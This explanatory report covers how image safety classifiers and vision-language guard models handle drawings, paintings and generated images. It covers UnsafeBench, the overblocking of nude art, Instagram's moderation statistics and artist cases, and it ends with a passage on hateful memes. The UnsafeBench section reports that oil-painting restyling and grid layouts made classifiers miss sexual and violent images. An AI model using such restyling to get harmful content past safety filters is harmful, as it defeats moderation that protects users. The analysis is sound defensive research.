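Here s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scaling factor. A matching formula does the same for each caption. To classify a new picture, the user writes a short description of each category and chooses the category whose description is most similar to the picture.

Training on captions might make recognition less dependent on style. A photograph, a sketch and an oil painting of a horse may all have the word "horse" in their captions, so training gives all three similar representations. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that, compared with earlier models, CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a set of harder collections, which included sketches and other artworks, by up to 75%.

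Later experiments suggest that the variety of the pictures mattered more than the captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same ImageNet pictures and found that the captions made the models no more robust.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how the choice of training pictures affects a model's accuracy. The researchers estimated that between 8% and 14% of a large web collection consisted of "renditions", such as paintings, sketches and graphics with simplified textures. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs, and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the collection. The first model was slightly more accurate than the second on natural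 images (39.7% against 37.0%) but much less accurate on renditions (17.8% against 39.6%). When the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8% and accuracy on natural images barely changed.

CLIP copes with drawings largely because it has trained on drawings. Its developers had suspected something like this. CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, worse than a very simple method that works on raw pixels, and the developers found almost no similar images in its training data.

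*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether developers need training examples of every style. The researchers trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of data and tested them on sketches of objects.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
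| The same, plus sketches of other objects in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside that list | 36.9% |
| Several styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training the model on a variety of styles helped with a style missing from its training data, though less than training on that style itself. Variety hardly helped with very rough, quickly drawn doodles.

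In the third row, adding some sketches unexpectedly made the model slightly worse, apparently because it learned a shortcut. The sketches in its training data showed only certain objects, so it tended to label any sketch as one of those objects. A moderation classifier could learn a similar shortcut. If nearly all the cartoons in its training data are harmless, it may treat a cartoon style as a sign of harmlessness and miss the cruel ones. None of the studies above tested this, but it is a reason to train guard models, which check content for safety, on harmful cartoons as well as harmless ones.

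Building a safety classifier on top of CLIP may lose some of CLIP's accuracy on art and sketches. When CLIP's developers trained an extra classifying layer on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on a collection of artistic renditions and by 2.8 points on sketches. Some safety classifiers are built in much the same way, with a layer trained on real-world images of nudity.

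### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (2024) measured how detectors handle this kind of shift when the pictures are harmful. The models it tested are now old, so its results are best treated as historical, but it remains one of the more direct tests.

Qu and colleagues used 158 phrases describing unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a huge index of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, most of them made with Stable Diffusion. They found 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labelled each one as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third helped settle disagreements. They discarded 2,786 images as unusable, for example because they were too blurry, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. They then sorted the unsafe images into eleven categories, including sexual content, violence and hate.

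The labellers' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A detector that disagrees with these labels is therefore not always wrong, and small differences between detectors may mean little.

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers. Five were conventional ones, and four of those used CLIP to extract features. The other three were vision-language models. One of the conventional classifiers, Q16, does not cover sexual content. The F1 scores of the other seven on sexual images were:

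| Classifier | Images used to train it for safety | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | Not disclosed | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

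MultiHeaded's score rose by 0.123 on generated images, while the scores of the three classifiers above it fell by between 0.054 and 0.106. If generated images were simply harder to judge, MultiHeaded's score should have fallen too. This suggests that a classifier does best on images like those it trained on.

The comparison has some weaknesses as a test of style. Many generated images imitate photographs, and some of the web images are probably drawings, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found drawings in a related collection. The two sets also differed in noise, subject and layout. LLaVA's score rose even more than MultiHeaded's, although nobody had trained it specifically on generated images of nudity. F1 also tends to be higher when more of the images are harmful, and 44% of the generated images were harmful, compared with 36% of the web images. If the sexual images followed the same pattern,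 it would account for part of MultiHeaded's rise and make the falls of the other three even more notable.

The pattern is less consistent outside sexual content. Q16, which was trained on real-world images, did worse on generated violence than on violence from the web (0.612 against 0.693), as expected. But in the "shocking" category it did much better on generated images than on web images (0.836 against 0.630), so training data isn't the only thing that matters.

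#### Changing the style and keeping the content

Qu and colleagues grouped the misjudged images by similarity to find what caused the errors. Two features stood out among the generated images that classifiers had wrongly passed as safe. Some showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and others combined several small pictures in a grid.

The researchers then ran a more controlled test on 40 realistic web images that NudeNet and NSFW_Detector had correctly flagged as sexual, or that Q16 had correctly flagged as violent. They made nine variants of each image, six in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three arranged as grids. After removing cases where editing had changed what the picture showed, they had 17 originals and 153 variants. The classifiers generally became less accurate as the oil-painting style grew stronger and as the grids gained squares.

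This design comes closer to isolating style than the comparison of web images with generated ones, because the content stays roughly the same. But 17 originals is a very small sample, especially since it was split between sexual and violent images, which went to different classifiers. The 153 variants aren't 153 independent tests, since nine come from each original. The researchers also picked originals that the classifiers got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Even an edit unrelated to style might have pushed a few borderline images below the threshold. Variants edited just as heavily but kept photographic would have shown how much of the fall was due to style.

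The test also used only unsafe originals, so it can show that a painterly style hides harmful content from a classifier, but not that the style makes harmless content look harmful. Riccio and colleagues tested that second possibility by running NSFW classifiers on real art.

#### Hateful images

Hate was among the hardest categories. Q16 had the best overall F1, at 0.533, and GPT-4V came second with 0.423. They made different mistakes:

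| | Hateful images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 30.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4V | 14.4% | 42.5% |

GPT-4V missed half as many hateful images as Q16 but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Its F1 and miss rate imply a precision of about 0.28, so around seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Both models did worse on generated images, where Q16's F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336 and GPT-4V's from 0.556 to 0.254.

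Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images. Some showed swastika tattoos or the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates widely on the message board 4chan. Tattoos and caricatures are both drawn, so style may have played a part. However, the models may not have connected the symbols with hatred. A model can recognise a cartoon of a man rubbing his hands and still miss its antisemitic meaning.

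#### Training on the missing kinds of image

Qu and colleagues also built their own detector, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of their labelled images, including the generated ones. On the remaining 20% it reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. It scored higher partly because it had been trained on the same labellers' judgements and GPT-4V had not.

Tests on five outside collections give a fairer comparison. PerspectiveVision beat GPT-4V on three of them and lost on two. Its biggest lead, 0.675 to 0.577, was on a collection of 800 generated images, which fits the idea that training on generated images helps.

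The researchers trained a simpler detector for comparison by adding a layer to CLIP. It had the highest score on the held-out *UnsafeBench* images, 0.859, but scored 0.365 on one of the outside collections. Testing it only on images from its own source would have made it look like the best detector.

### What newer tests have measured

Researchers can also test whether style affects recognition by asking vision-language models to describe pictures. In *SAVER*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2025) used software to redraw photographs of everyday scenes, each with at least five labelled objects, as cartoons, video-game scenes, graffiti, paintings and sketches. Including the originals, they had 1,800 images. They asked thirteen models to describe each image in detail, then counted the objects mentioned that were not in the picture.

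The table gives the share of mentioned objects that were wrong, for four of the models.

| Model | Photograph | Cartoon | Painting | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 10.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.0% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

All thirteen models had a higher error rate on each of the five styles than on the photographs. GPT-4o's error rate more than doubled on cartoons but rose by less than a point on sketches. The results look a little less uniform when measured by the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object. For Gemini, that share fell from 18.3% on photographs to 13.3% on sketches, although for GPT-4o it rose from 16.7% on photographs to 29.0% on cartoons.

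Li and colleagues think that the models rely on language patterns when the visual evidence is weak. A model that recognises a table and some plates may add a fork because forks usually go with plates. As evidence, they found that real objects had stronger links to the image in the models' early layers than invented ones did. Their method, also called SAVER, uses those early layers to adjust each word as the model writes. With MiniGPT-4, it cut the share of descriptions containing an error from 33.9% to 27.3%, averaged over photographs and all five styles. It helped about as much with photographs as with other pictures, so it seems to reduce invented objects in general without doing much to close the gap between styles.

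The scenes in *SAVER* were harmless, so mistakes such as reporting a nonexistent fork were not moderation errors. But a model that adds or misses objects in a cartoon is less able to judge whether the cartoon shows a weapon or a wound. The thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The cartoons were also redrawn photographs, which tend to keep realistic proportions, and a cartoonist might exaggerate much more.

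*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three safety checkers with the labels two people agreed on for 400 generated images. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people had a kappa of 0.786, far higher than in *UnsafeBench*.

| Checker | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| SD Safety Checker (called SD_Filter in *UnsafeBench*) | 59.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion (apparently the same as MultiHeaded) | 73.5% |
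| OpenAI's Moderation API | 89.2% |

The order fits the earlier finding that training on generated images helps. However, the people labelled violent, hateful, disturbing and political images as well as sexual ones, while *UnsafeBench* lists SD_Filter as covering only sexual content. Some of its disagreements with them therefore arise because it covers fewer categories. Even the best checker disagreed with people on about 43 of the 400 images, and the agreement rates don't show how many of those were misses and how many were false alarms.

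Newer guard models are not always closer to human judgement. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), five doctoral students and several automated checkers labelled the same sets of 1,000 generated images, which came from image generators with different safeguards. In one set, people labelled 44.1% unsafe. Two recent guard models, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4, came close, with 43.1% and 40.2%, while NudeNet flagged only 29.7%. In a set with stronger safeguards, people labelled 13.1% unsafe and the two guard models only about 7%, while NudeNet flagged 16.7%. These are totals, so two checkers could flag the same number of images without flagging the same ones.

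Guard models also seem to agree with one another more on photographs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four of them on 1.5 million real photographs from the web and reports much closer agreement than on synthetic images, with all four models passing 93.9% of the photographs. Distribution shift could explain the difference, but agreement is also easier when nearly every picture is harmless.

In *Going PLACES* (2026), ShieldGemma 2 passed as safe 55.5% of the generated images that participants in the Global South found harmful. Many of those harms were local or cultural, and the model checked only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so the misses can't be attributed to style.

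None of these 2026 tests reports separate results for photographs, paintings and cartoons, and a search found no test of current guard models that does. Such a test would need harmful and harmless scenes in each style to measure both misses and false alarms.

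## Nude art mistaken for pornography

A classifier overblocks nude art when it recognises nakedness and treats all of it as pornography. If it fails to recognise the body in a painting, the painting stays online, which is the right result on a platform that allows nude art. Researchers have measured how often classifiers overblock real artworks, and artists have complained about it for years. The complaints are harder to interpret than the measurements, because platforms rarely explain whether a rule, a classifier or a reviewer caused a removal.

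### Counting skin

Early nudity detectors used the colour of each pixel to decide whether it could be skin, then divided the number of skin pixels by the total. Engineers often converted the image to a colour system such as HSV, which stores hue separately from brightness, so that shadows on skin would matter less. They also trained statistical models to separate skin colours from all others.

Suppose a detector flags any picture that is more than 40% skin, and it receives these four invented pictures, each with 200 × 200 = 40,000 pixels.

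| Picture | Skin pixels | Share | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up portrait of a man in a shirt | 22,000 | 55% | Yes |
| Woman in a bikini | 18,000 | 45% | Yes |
| Painted nude that fills the canvas | 20,000 | 50% | Yes |
| Couple having sex at the far end of a room | 5,000 | 12.5% | No |

According to Riccio and colleagues, this method's main faults are that it is sensitive to lighting, copes badly with the range of human skin colours, and depends on a ratio fixed in advance. It misclassifies people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies, whose skin fills more of the picture. Art poses a more basic problem, because a painting and a pornographic photograph can show the same amount of skin, so even measuring skin perfectly could not tell them apart.

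Convolutional networks replaced filters that counted skin-colored pixels because the networks can also use clues such as pose and setting. Whether they learned to distinguish art from pornography depends on their training data, which companies often keep private.

### Three classifiers on art and pornography

Riccio and colleagues tested three NSFW classifiers that anyone can download. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 are both built on ResNet-50, the network that relied on small details in the texture experiments. Private Detector comes from the dating app Bumble, which trained it on its own private data. Each classifier sorted three collections of pictures into safe and unsafe:

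- 143 contemporary artworks showing nudity, by almost 80 artists, which social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art online, supplied them.
- 3,173 works tagged as male or female nudes on WikiArt, an online art collection.
- 3,043 pornographic images from 15 Reddit forums. The researchers chose recent posts, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on them.

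The table gives the share of each collection that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

| | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

It is easier to compare the classifiers if each one screens 1,000 WikiArt nudes and 1,000 pornographic images.

| | Pornography caught | Pornography missed | Artworks flagged |
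|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 958 | 42 | 80 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 947 | 53 | 358 |
| Private Detector | 722 | 278 | 74 |

OpenNSFW2 wrongly flags more art than NudeNet and also misses more pornography. Switching from NudeNet to Private Detector would spare six more paintings but let through 236 more pornographic images. On contemporary works like the censored ones, the switch would spare 132 more in every 1,000 while letting through the same number of extra pornographic images, which a platform for artists might accept.

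Riccio and colleagues conclude that Private Detector flags less art because it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not because it is better at recognising art. That seems right, although they tested each classifier at only one cut-off. Testing all three at several cut-offs would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of cut-off.

All three classifiers flagged the censored works significantly more often than the WikiArt nudes. One likely reason is style, since 67% of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, and the classifiers learned mainly from photographs. If so, the WikiArt rates may be low partly because the classifiers failed to recognise painted bodies. The gap could also arise because famous paintings may have been labelled safe in the classifiers' training data, and because the censored works were in the test only because a platform had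 already censored them. Riccio and colleagues did not compare photographs with paintings within either collection, so the cause remains uncertain.

The classifiers also often gave different results from one another. All three flagged only 5 of the censored works, and all three passed 55. The two groups were about equally explicit, but the flagged works tended to show the body near the centre with fewer objects around it. On WikiArt, all three flagged 81 works and all three passed 1,921. The results were split for the other 1,171, more than a third of the collection, so whether a platform flagged those works would depend on which classifier it used.

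Every classifier passed 55 of the censored works, which is a reason not to treat these models as copies of the platforms' own. Riccio and colleagues used open models because outsiders cannot test the platforms' systems and the technology is thought to be similar. They suggest that platforms may use stricter classifiers or apply their own policies, or that classifiers may have improved since the removals. Reviewers may also have removed some works after user complaints. The flag rates are therefore good evidence about the three open classifiers but only indirect evidence about Instagram or Facebook.

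### Women, older paintings and one painter

Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of WikiArt's female nudes that the classifier flagged, and the second is the percentage of male nudes.

| Date of the work | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3 / 8.0 | 50.8 / 42.0 | 9.7 / 7.3 |
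| 1800–1850 | 13.4 / 9.8 | 45.5 / 55.7 | 6.2 / 3.3 |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8 / 8.4 | 38.9 / 44.3 | 9.7 / 6.1 |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8 / 3.5 | 36.9 / 34.0 | 8.1 / 2.5 |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9 / 4.2 | 29.8 / 31.0 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9 / 1.0 | 20.6 / 17.9 | 5.6 / 2.1 |
| All periods | 8.3 / 5.5 | 35.0 / 35.7 | 7.7 / 4.5 |

The overall gap between women and men is statistically significant for NudeNet and Private Detector, but OpenNSFW2 shows almost no gap. Training a network to find nudity therefore does not inevitably produce this bias. WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so even a classifier with equal error rates for both sexes would remove far more pictures of women.

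Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found a much larger gap between women and men in everyday photographs. They tested three other classifiers on two collections of photographs. The gap was by far the largest for a small network built on CLIP, which flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in the first collection, and 5.1% and 0.8% in the second. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera.

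To find out why, the researchers covered random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed. The classifier's score depended mainly on faces, especially women's faces. In one photograph, it depended on a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin. Among 11,685 pictures without people, the classifier flagged only one.

A classifier that treats a woman's face as evidence of pornography would be bad at judging nude art that depicts women. But Leu and colleagues counted every photograph as safe and did not match the men and women for clothing or pose. If the web photographs of women were more revealing on average, that would explain part of the gap between women and men. The researchers also did not measure how much pornography the classifiers missed, so the study can't show which classifier is best overall.

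NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 both flagged works from before 1900 more often than later ones. This may be because classifiers flag art that resembles a photograph. Many painters before 1900 rendered skin smoothly and bodies in realistic proportions, whereas many twentieth-century painters flattened or distorted the body. All three classifiers flagged John William Godward's *Campaspe*, a polished classical nude, but they also flagged a nude by Lucian Freud, who is known for thick, visible brushstrokes, so smooth paint cannot be the whole explanation.

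The results varied widely by artist. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works in the WikiArt collection by Zinaida Serebriakova, a Russian painter who worked mostly in the first half of the twentieth century. At the average rate, they would have agreed on one or two. They agreed on 3 of the 54 works by Amedeo Modigliani, whose nudes have mask-like faces and stretched bodies.

Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that some styles attract more censorship than others. They picked out Serebriakova after seeing the results, which usually exaggerates a difference, but 11 out of 53 is too many to be due to chance. It is less certain that style is the cause, because an artist's pictures also share subjects, poses and models, and the study did not separate these from style. Using software to redraw Serebriakova's pictures in Modigliani's style, and his in hers, could help to show whether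 style is responsible.

### Why further training did not help

An obvious remedy is to train the classifiers on art. Riccio and colleagues set aside 145 WikiArt nudes, 145 pornographic images and all the censored works for testing, and continued training each classifier on the remaining nudes and pornographic images. For NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, they adjusted only the last layer.

All three classifiers reached over 95% accuracy on the new WikiArt and Reddit test images. None improved much on the censored works, and one became much worse.

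| | Censored works passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

Riccio and colleagues infer that the picture alone may not contain enough information to separate this kind of art from pornography. A simpler explanation is that a classifier could score very well by learning to distinguish paintings from photographs. The examples of art came from WikiArt, where most works are paintings, and the examples of pornography came from Reddit, where people mostly post photographs. Such a classifier would tend to flag artistic photographs, and the censored collection contains many of them. The same kind of shortcut led small CLIP models to label any sketch as one of the few objects that appeared as sketches in their training data.

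The study did not test this explanation. Testing it would require training on artistic photographs as well as paintings, and ideally on some pornographic drawings, so that the medium no longer predicted the label. Until then, the failure is evidence that training on Old Master paintings would not stop classifiers from censoring contemporary photographers, and weaker evidence that no classifier could distinguish nude art from pornography using pixels alone.

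### Comparing pictures with labels in words

The researchers' other remedy worked better. They had CLIP compare each picture with ten labels in words, five for each side:

- For art: "Artistic Nudity", "Nude Art", "Fine Art Nudity", "Nude Portraiture" and "Human Form in Art".
- For pornography: "Porn", "Sexually Explicit Nudity", "Obscene Nudity", "Adult Material" and "NSFW".

In the fullest version of the test, all ten labels vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its label's similarity to the picture. In effect, a picture x is safe if

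s(x, a₁) + … + s(x, a₅) > s(x, p₁) + … + s(x, p₅)

where s is the similarity, the a's are the art labels and the p's are the pornography labels. If a painting had an average similarity of 0.26 to the art labels and 0.22 to the others, the sums would be 1.30 and 1.10, and it would pass. Nobody has to train the system on examples of either category, and an art expert can change the labels without writing any code.

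With ten labels, this method correctly classified 84.7% of the censored works, 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes and 82.8% of the pornography. It was more accurate than Private Detector on all three collections. Out of 1,000 WikiArt nudes and 1,000 pornographic images, it would flag 59 fewer artworks than NudeNet but miss 130 more pornographic images.

None of the pornographic images that CLIP missed showed intercourse, and most were of women in refined poses and flattering light. CLIP seems to have classified nudes by whether they looked like art. A platform that used only this method would give people who post pornography a reason to make it look like art.

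The CLIP method uses the same ten labels for every picture and no caption, title or artist's name, so all its information about a particular work comes from the pixels. Riccio and colleagues present the result as a gain from combining images with text, but it counts against their suggestion that pixels may not be enough, because CLIP did better than the retrained classifiers on the same pictures. CLIP had probably learned from captioned art as well as captioned photographs. Adding the text that accompanies a particular post might help further, but the researchers did not test this.

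The art labels may matter as much as CLIP itself. Leu and colleagues also audited the safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It too uses CLIP, comparing pictures with 17 concepts, all for unsafe content, and flagging any picture close enough to one of them. The developers have not published the list. The checker flagged photographs of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because of their shapes. A competing label such as "food" might have prevented some of these mistakes, as "Fine Art Nudity" seems to do for paintings.

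Shapes can mislead other filters too. *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* (Bailey, 2018) shows the artist Tom White with four abstract artworks rated NSFW.

### Artworks in the middle of the scale

The classifiers in these tests gave a yes or no, but many produce a score first, and nude art often falls in the middle of the scale. Recent evidence of this comes from *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a collection of pictures for training image generators. The team started from 2.9 billion pairs of images and captions and kept 103.8 million. To remove sexual images, they ran their own detector, one called Falcon and one from Bumble, apparently the same Private Detector that missed so much pornography in the earlier test. They deleted any image that at least one of the three flagged, which removed 1.19 million images.

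They then divided the Bumble scores into five bands and looked at examples. The pictures became steadily more explicit from one band to the next. The middle band contained mainly mildly unsafe or even safe images, and its nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings. Falcon, which gives only a yes or no, also rejected many pictures that were not clearly unsafe.

Aubin and colleagues deliberately accepted these losses because they wanted to miss as little pornography as possible. They deleted every image that any detector flagged, so the detectors' mistakes can add up. If three detectors each wrongly flagged a different 5% of the nude paintings, this rule would remove 15% of them. The researchers don't report how many artworks they lost.

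This is a reasonable choice for a dataset, since nobody has a right to appear in one and the builders can do without a few thousand sculptures. However, generators trained on the collection will have fewer examples of the nude in art. A platform that followed the same rule would be deleting people's work. Because these pictures tend to score in the middle band, a single cut-off would put nearly all of them on one side or the other. The platform could probably do better by checking pictures with medium scores a second time.

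### When the rule is the cause

Some artworks are removed because they break a platform's rules, not because a classifier made a mistake. Lapham's Quarterly quotes an older version of Facebook's rules, which already allowed nude paintings and sculptures but otherwise banned images of genitals, buttocks and women's nipples. Under those rules, a painting of a bare-breasted woman was allowed, but a photograph of her probably wasn't, however artistic it was.

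This matters for the 143 censored works, because two-thirds of them are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Instagram accounts for at least 80 of the removals and Facebook for at least 22. In many of these cases, the platform may have applied its rule correctly, in which case the removal was not overblocking in the strict sense and the artists' complaint is about the rule itself. Riccio and colleagues counted every flag on these works as an error, so their results measure how often a classifier would hide art if a platform's rules allowed all of it.

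Meta removes sexual imagery by default to keep out pictures of people who did not consent or were under age, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It makes exceptions for protest, education and medicine when the purpose is clear. Meta is concerned here with harm done in making an image, and it assumes the worst whenever consent is uncertain. This is a reason to be strict with photographs, but it does not apply to a marble statue and applies only weakly to most paintings.

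Advertisements face a stricter rule. Lapham's Quarterly recounts how Facebook rejected an advertisement for a romance novel because it showed a woman's bare upper back. Whether software or a person made that decision, a representative upheld it when the novelist disputed it, saying that the picture implied nudity and that the company did not allow a sexual undertone in advertisements. Museums that pay to promote an exhibition of nudes could also have their advertisements rejected, even if their ordinary posts are allowed.

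### How often Instagram reverses a nudity removal

Between January and June 2025, Instagram removed 1,702,347 ordinary posts and other items in the European Union for adult nudity and sexual activity, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which EU law requires. Software made 1,563,704 of these removals, or 92%.

Users complained about 364,143 nudity removals on Instagram, and the platform restored 215,448 items, or 59 for every 100 complaints. The figure was 16 for hateful conduct and 37 for all rules together, so people who appeal against a nudity decision have a better chance than most people who appeal.

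These restorations equal about 13% of all nudity removals in the period, but that is only a rough guide to the error rate. Instagram had removed some of the restored posts in earlier months. Users probably appeal more often when they have a good case, and many never appeal. Meta also says that not every restoration corrects an error. The report has no separate figure for art, so the restored posts may be mostly holiday photographs.

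Newer figures from Meta do not show how often nude art is mistaken for pornography. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 92% of Instagram's removals in the first half of 2026 were correct, but that average covers every rule. The company also reports that it has begun to use large language models against nudity on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity that breaks the rules fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence measures underblocking, so it would fall whether the new models were better at recognising art or removed more of everything.

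Besides removing posts, Instagram can demote them, which means showing them to fewer people. It demoted 1,849,505 items for nudity in the same six months, more than it removed, and software made all of those decisions. Meta notes that a demotion does not mean the post broke a rule. Users complained about only 489 of the nudity demotions, and Instagram lifted 258. Complaints may be rare because most people have no way of noticing a demotion.

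### What is known about individual cases

Artists who depend on social media can lose sales and contacts when a platform removes their work. In *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) interviewed 14 visual artists whose work platforms had removed or hidden. The artists described professional, financial and emotional harm, and effects on the art itself. They wanted platforms to treat art as a special case, explain their decisions and offer a way to challenge them. Because all 14 had experienced censorship, the interviews are good evidence of how it affects artists but not of how common it is. Artists usually have to guess why a platform removed or hid their work, as the best-known cases show.

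#### Old masters and ancient figures

Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866) is a close view of a woman's genitals and torso. Facebook has blocked it, along with paintings by Rubens and ancient Roman statues, according to *Art Censorship on Social Media*, a project page from ELLIS Alicante, the research institute where some of these studies' authors work. The page attributes censorship to content moderation algorithms in general but gives no cause for any of these cases. The rule that Lapham's Quarterly quotes would have allowed a photograph of the Courbet. If that rule was in force at the time, blocking the painting was an error, but either a classifier or a human reviewer could have made it.

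Bailey mentions the Venus of Willendorf, a palm-sized limestone figure of a woman from roughly 30,000 years ago, as a famous example of art that Facebook has flagged. The cause is not established in this case either. Some classifiers trained on photographs mistake doughnuts for pornography, so a classifier could have made a similar mistake with this faceless stone figure.

#### Jago's female David

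In August 2025, Meta restricted posts by the Italian sculptor Jago, who had published photographs and videos of a female version of Michelangelo's *David*. Il Globo, carrying an ANSA news agency report, reports that Meta's algorithm flagged the statue's breasts. Meta then reportedly sent Jago a warning and reduced the reach of his whole account, so that people who did not already follow him could not see it. Jago said that this was roughly the tenth such incident, that Meta's guidelines allowed artistic nudes, and that the company had never replied to letters about them.

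Accounts of the case conflict. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation System Censors Artistic Nude Content by Sculptor Jago*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes machine-written commentary that describes an automated system acting without human oversight. But Jago told ANSA that the software only flags possible problems and a person makes the final decision. According to a *La Repubblica* headline listed in the same entry, Meta deleted a post, whereas ANSA describes only reduced reach. None of these reports includes an explanation from Meta.

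A classifier is the most likely cause of the reduced reach, since software made all of Instagram's nudity demotions in the EU in the first half of the year. But this inference relies on data from an earlier period, and Meta may handle restrictions on a whole account differently. If Meta only demoted the posts, it may not have decided that they broke any rule, which would explain how the statue could be both allowed and hidden.

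#### Emma Shapiro's account

Emma Shapiro is an American artist living in Spain and one of the activists behind Don't Delete Art, the group that supplied the 143 censored works. In 2018, she opened an Instagram account for a project about the different treatment of men's and women's nipples. Women send her photographs of their nipples, which she turns into stickers for people to put up in public places.

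Instagram had already taken down a promotional photograph for her book *Cut Out* in 2021 under its rule on adult nudity and sexual activity, according to 1854 Photography's *How artists are fighting Instagram’s nipple censorship*. It is not known whether a classifier or a human reviewer applied the rule.

The later case is less straightforward because Instagram's suspension notice did not mention nudity. *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Instagram suspended the project's account after Shapiro posted a short video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. Shapiro appealed through the app, and Instagram permanently deleted the account the next day, 8 December 2025. The suspension notice cited "account integrity", a category that normally covers behaviour such as spam, impersonation and attempts to evade enforcement. Her lawyers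 say that the notice identified no such conduct and that she had no chance to explain herself.

The only evidence that a nudity classifier reacted to the stickers is that the suspension followed the video. Earlier nudity violations could instead have counted against the account, for example, or unrelated software could have mistaken it for spam. In the EU, Instagram terminated 37.2 million accounts for account integrity in the first half of 2025, more than 99% of them automatically, and nearly all of those decisions must have had nothing to do with art. Users complained about 8.5 million such terminations, and Meta restored 2.9 million accounts, so serious mistakes in this category are fairly common.

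Shapiro's lawyers have complained to the Spanish regulator that Meta broke EU law by failing to give clear reasons or an effective appeal, and by imposing a disproportionate penalty. They have also taken the dispute to User Rights, a body that settles moderation disputes out of court, which confirmed in June 2026 that it had contacted Meta.

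## Memes that are harmful only as a combination of picture and words

A detector can recognise everything in a meme and still misjudge it. A meme here is a picture that people reuse with new text each time. Some hateful memes have words that are hateful by themselves, like a Squidward cartoon whose text denies the Holocaust, and software that reads text has a fair chance of catching those. Others are hateful only when the picture and words are combined. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give a mild example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. The sentence "love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but the sentence printed over the skunk is an insult. "Look how many people love you" has the same effect over a picture of a tumbleweed.

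*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two real memes with the same joke about a truck that comes with a dishwasher. The dishwasher is an appliance in one meme and a woman in the other.

### How the Hateful Memes dataset works

Kiela and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, built the dataset that most research in this area uses. They started from more than a million images posted in public groups in the United States and filtered out duplicates, pictures that were not memes and anything containing a slur. Annotators then rebuilt each remaining meme on a stock photograph that kept its meaning, which avoided copyright problems and removed some accidental visual clues. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, which took annotators an average of 27 minutes each.

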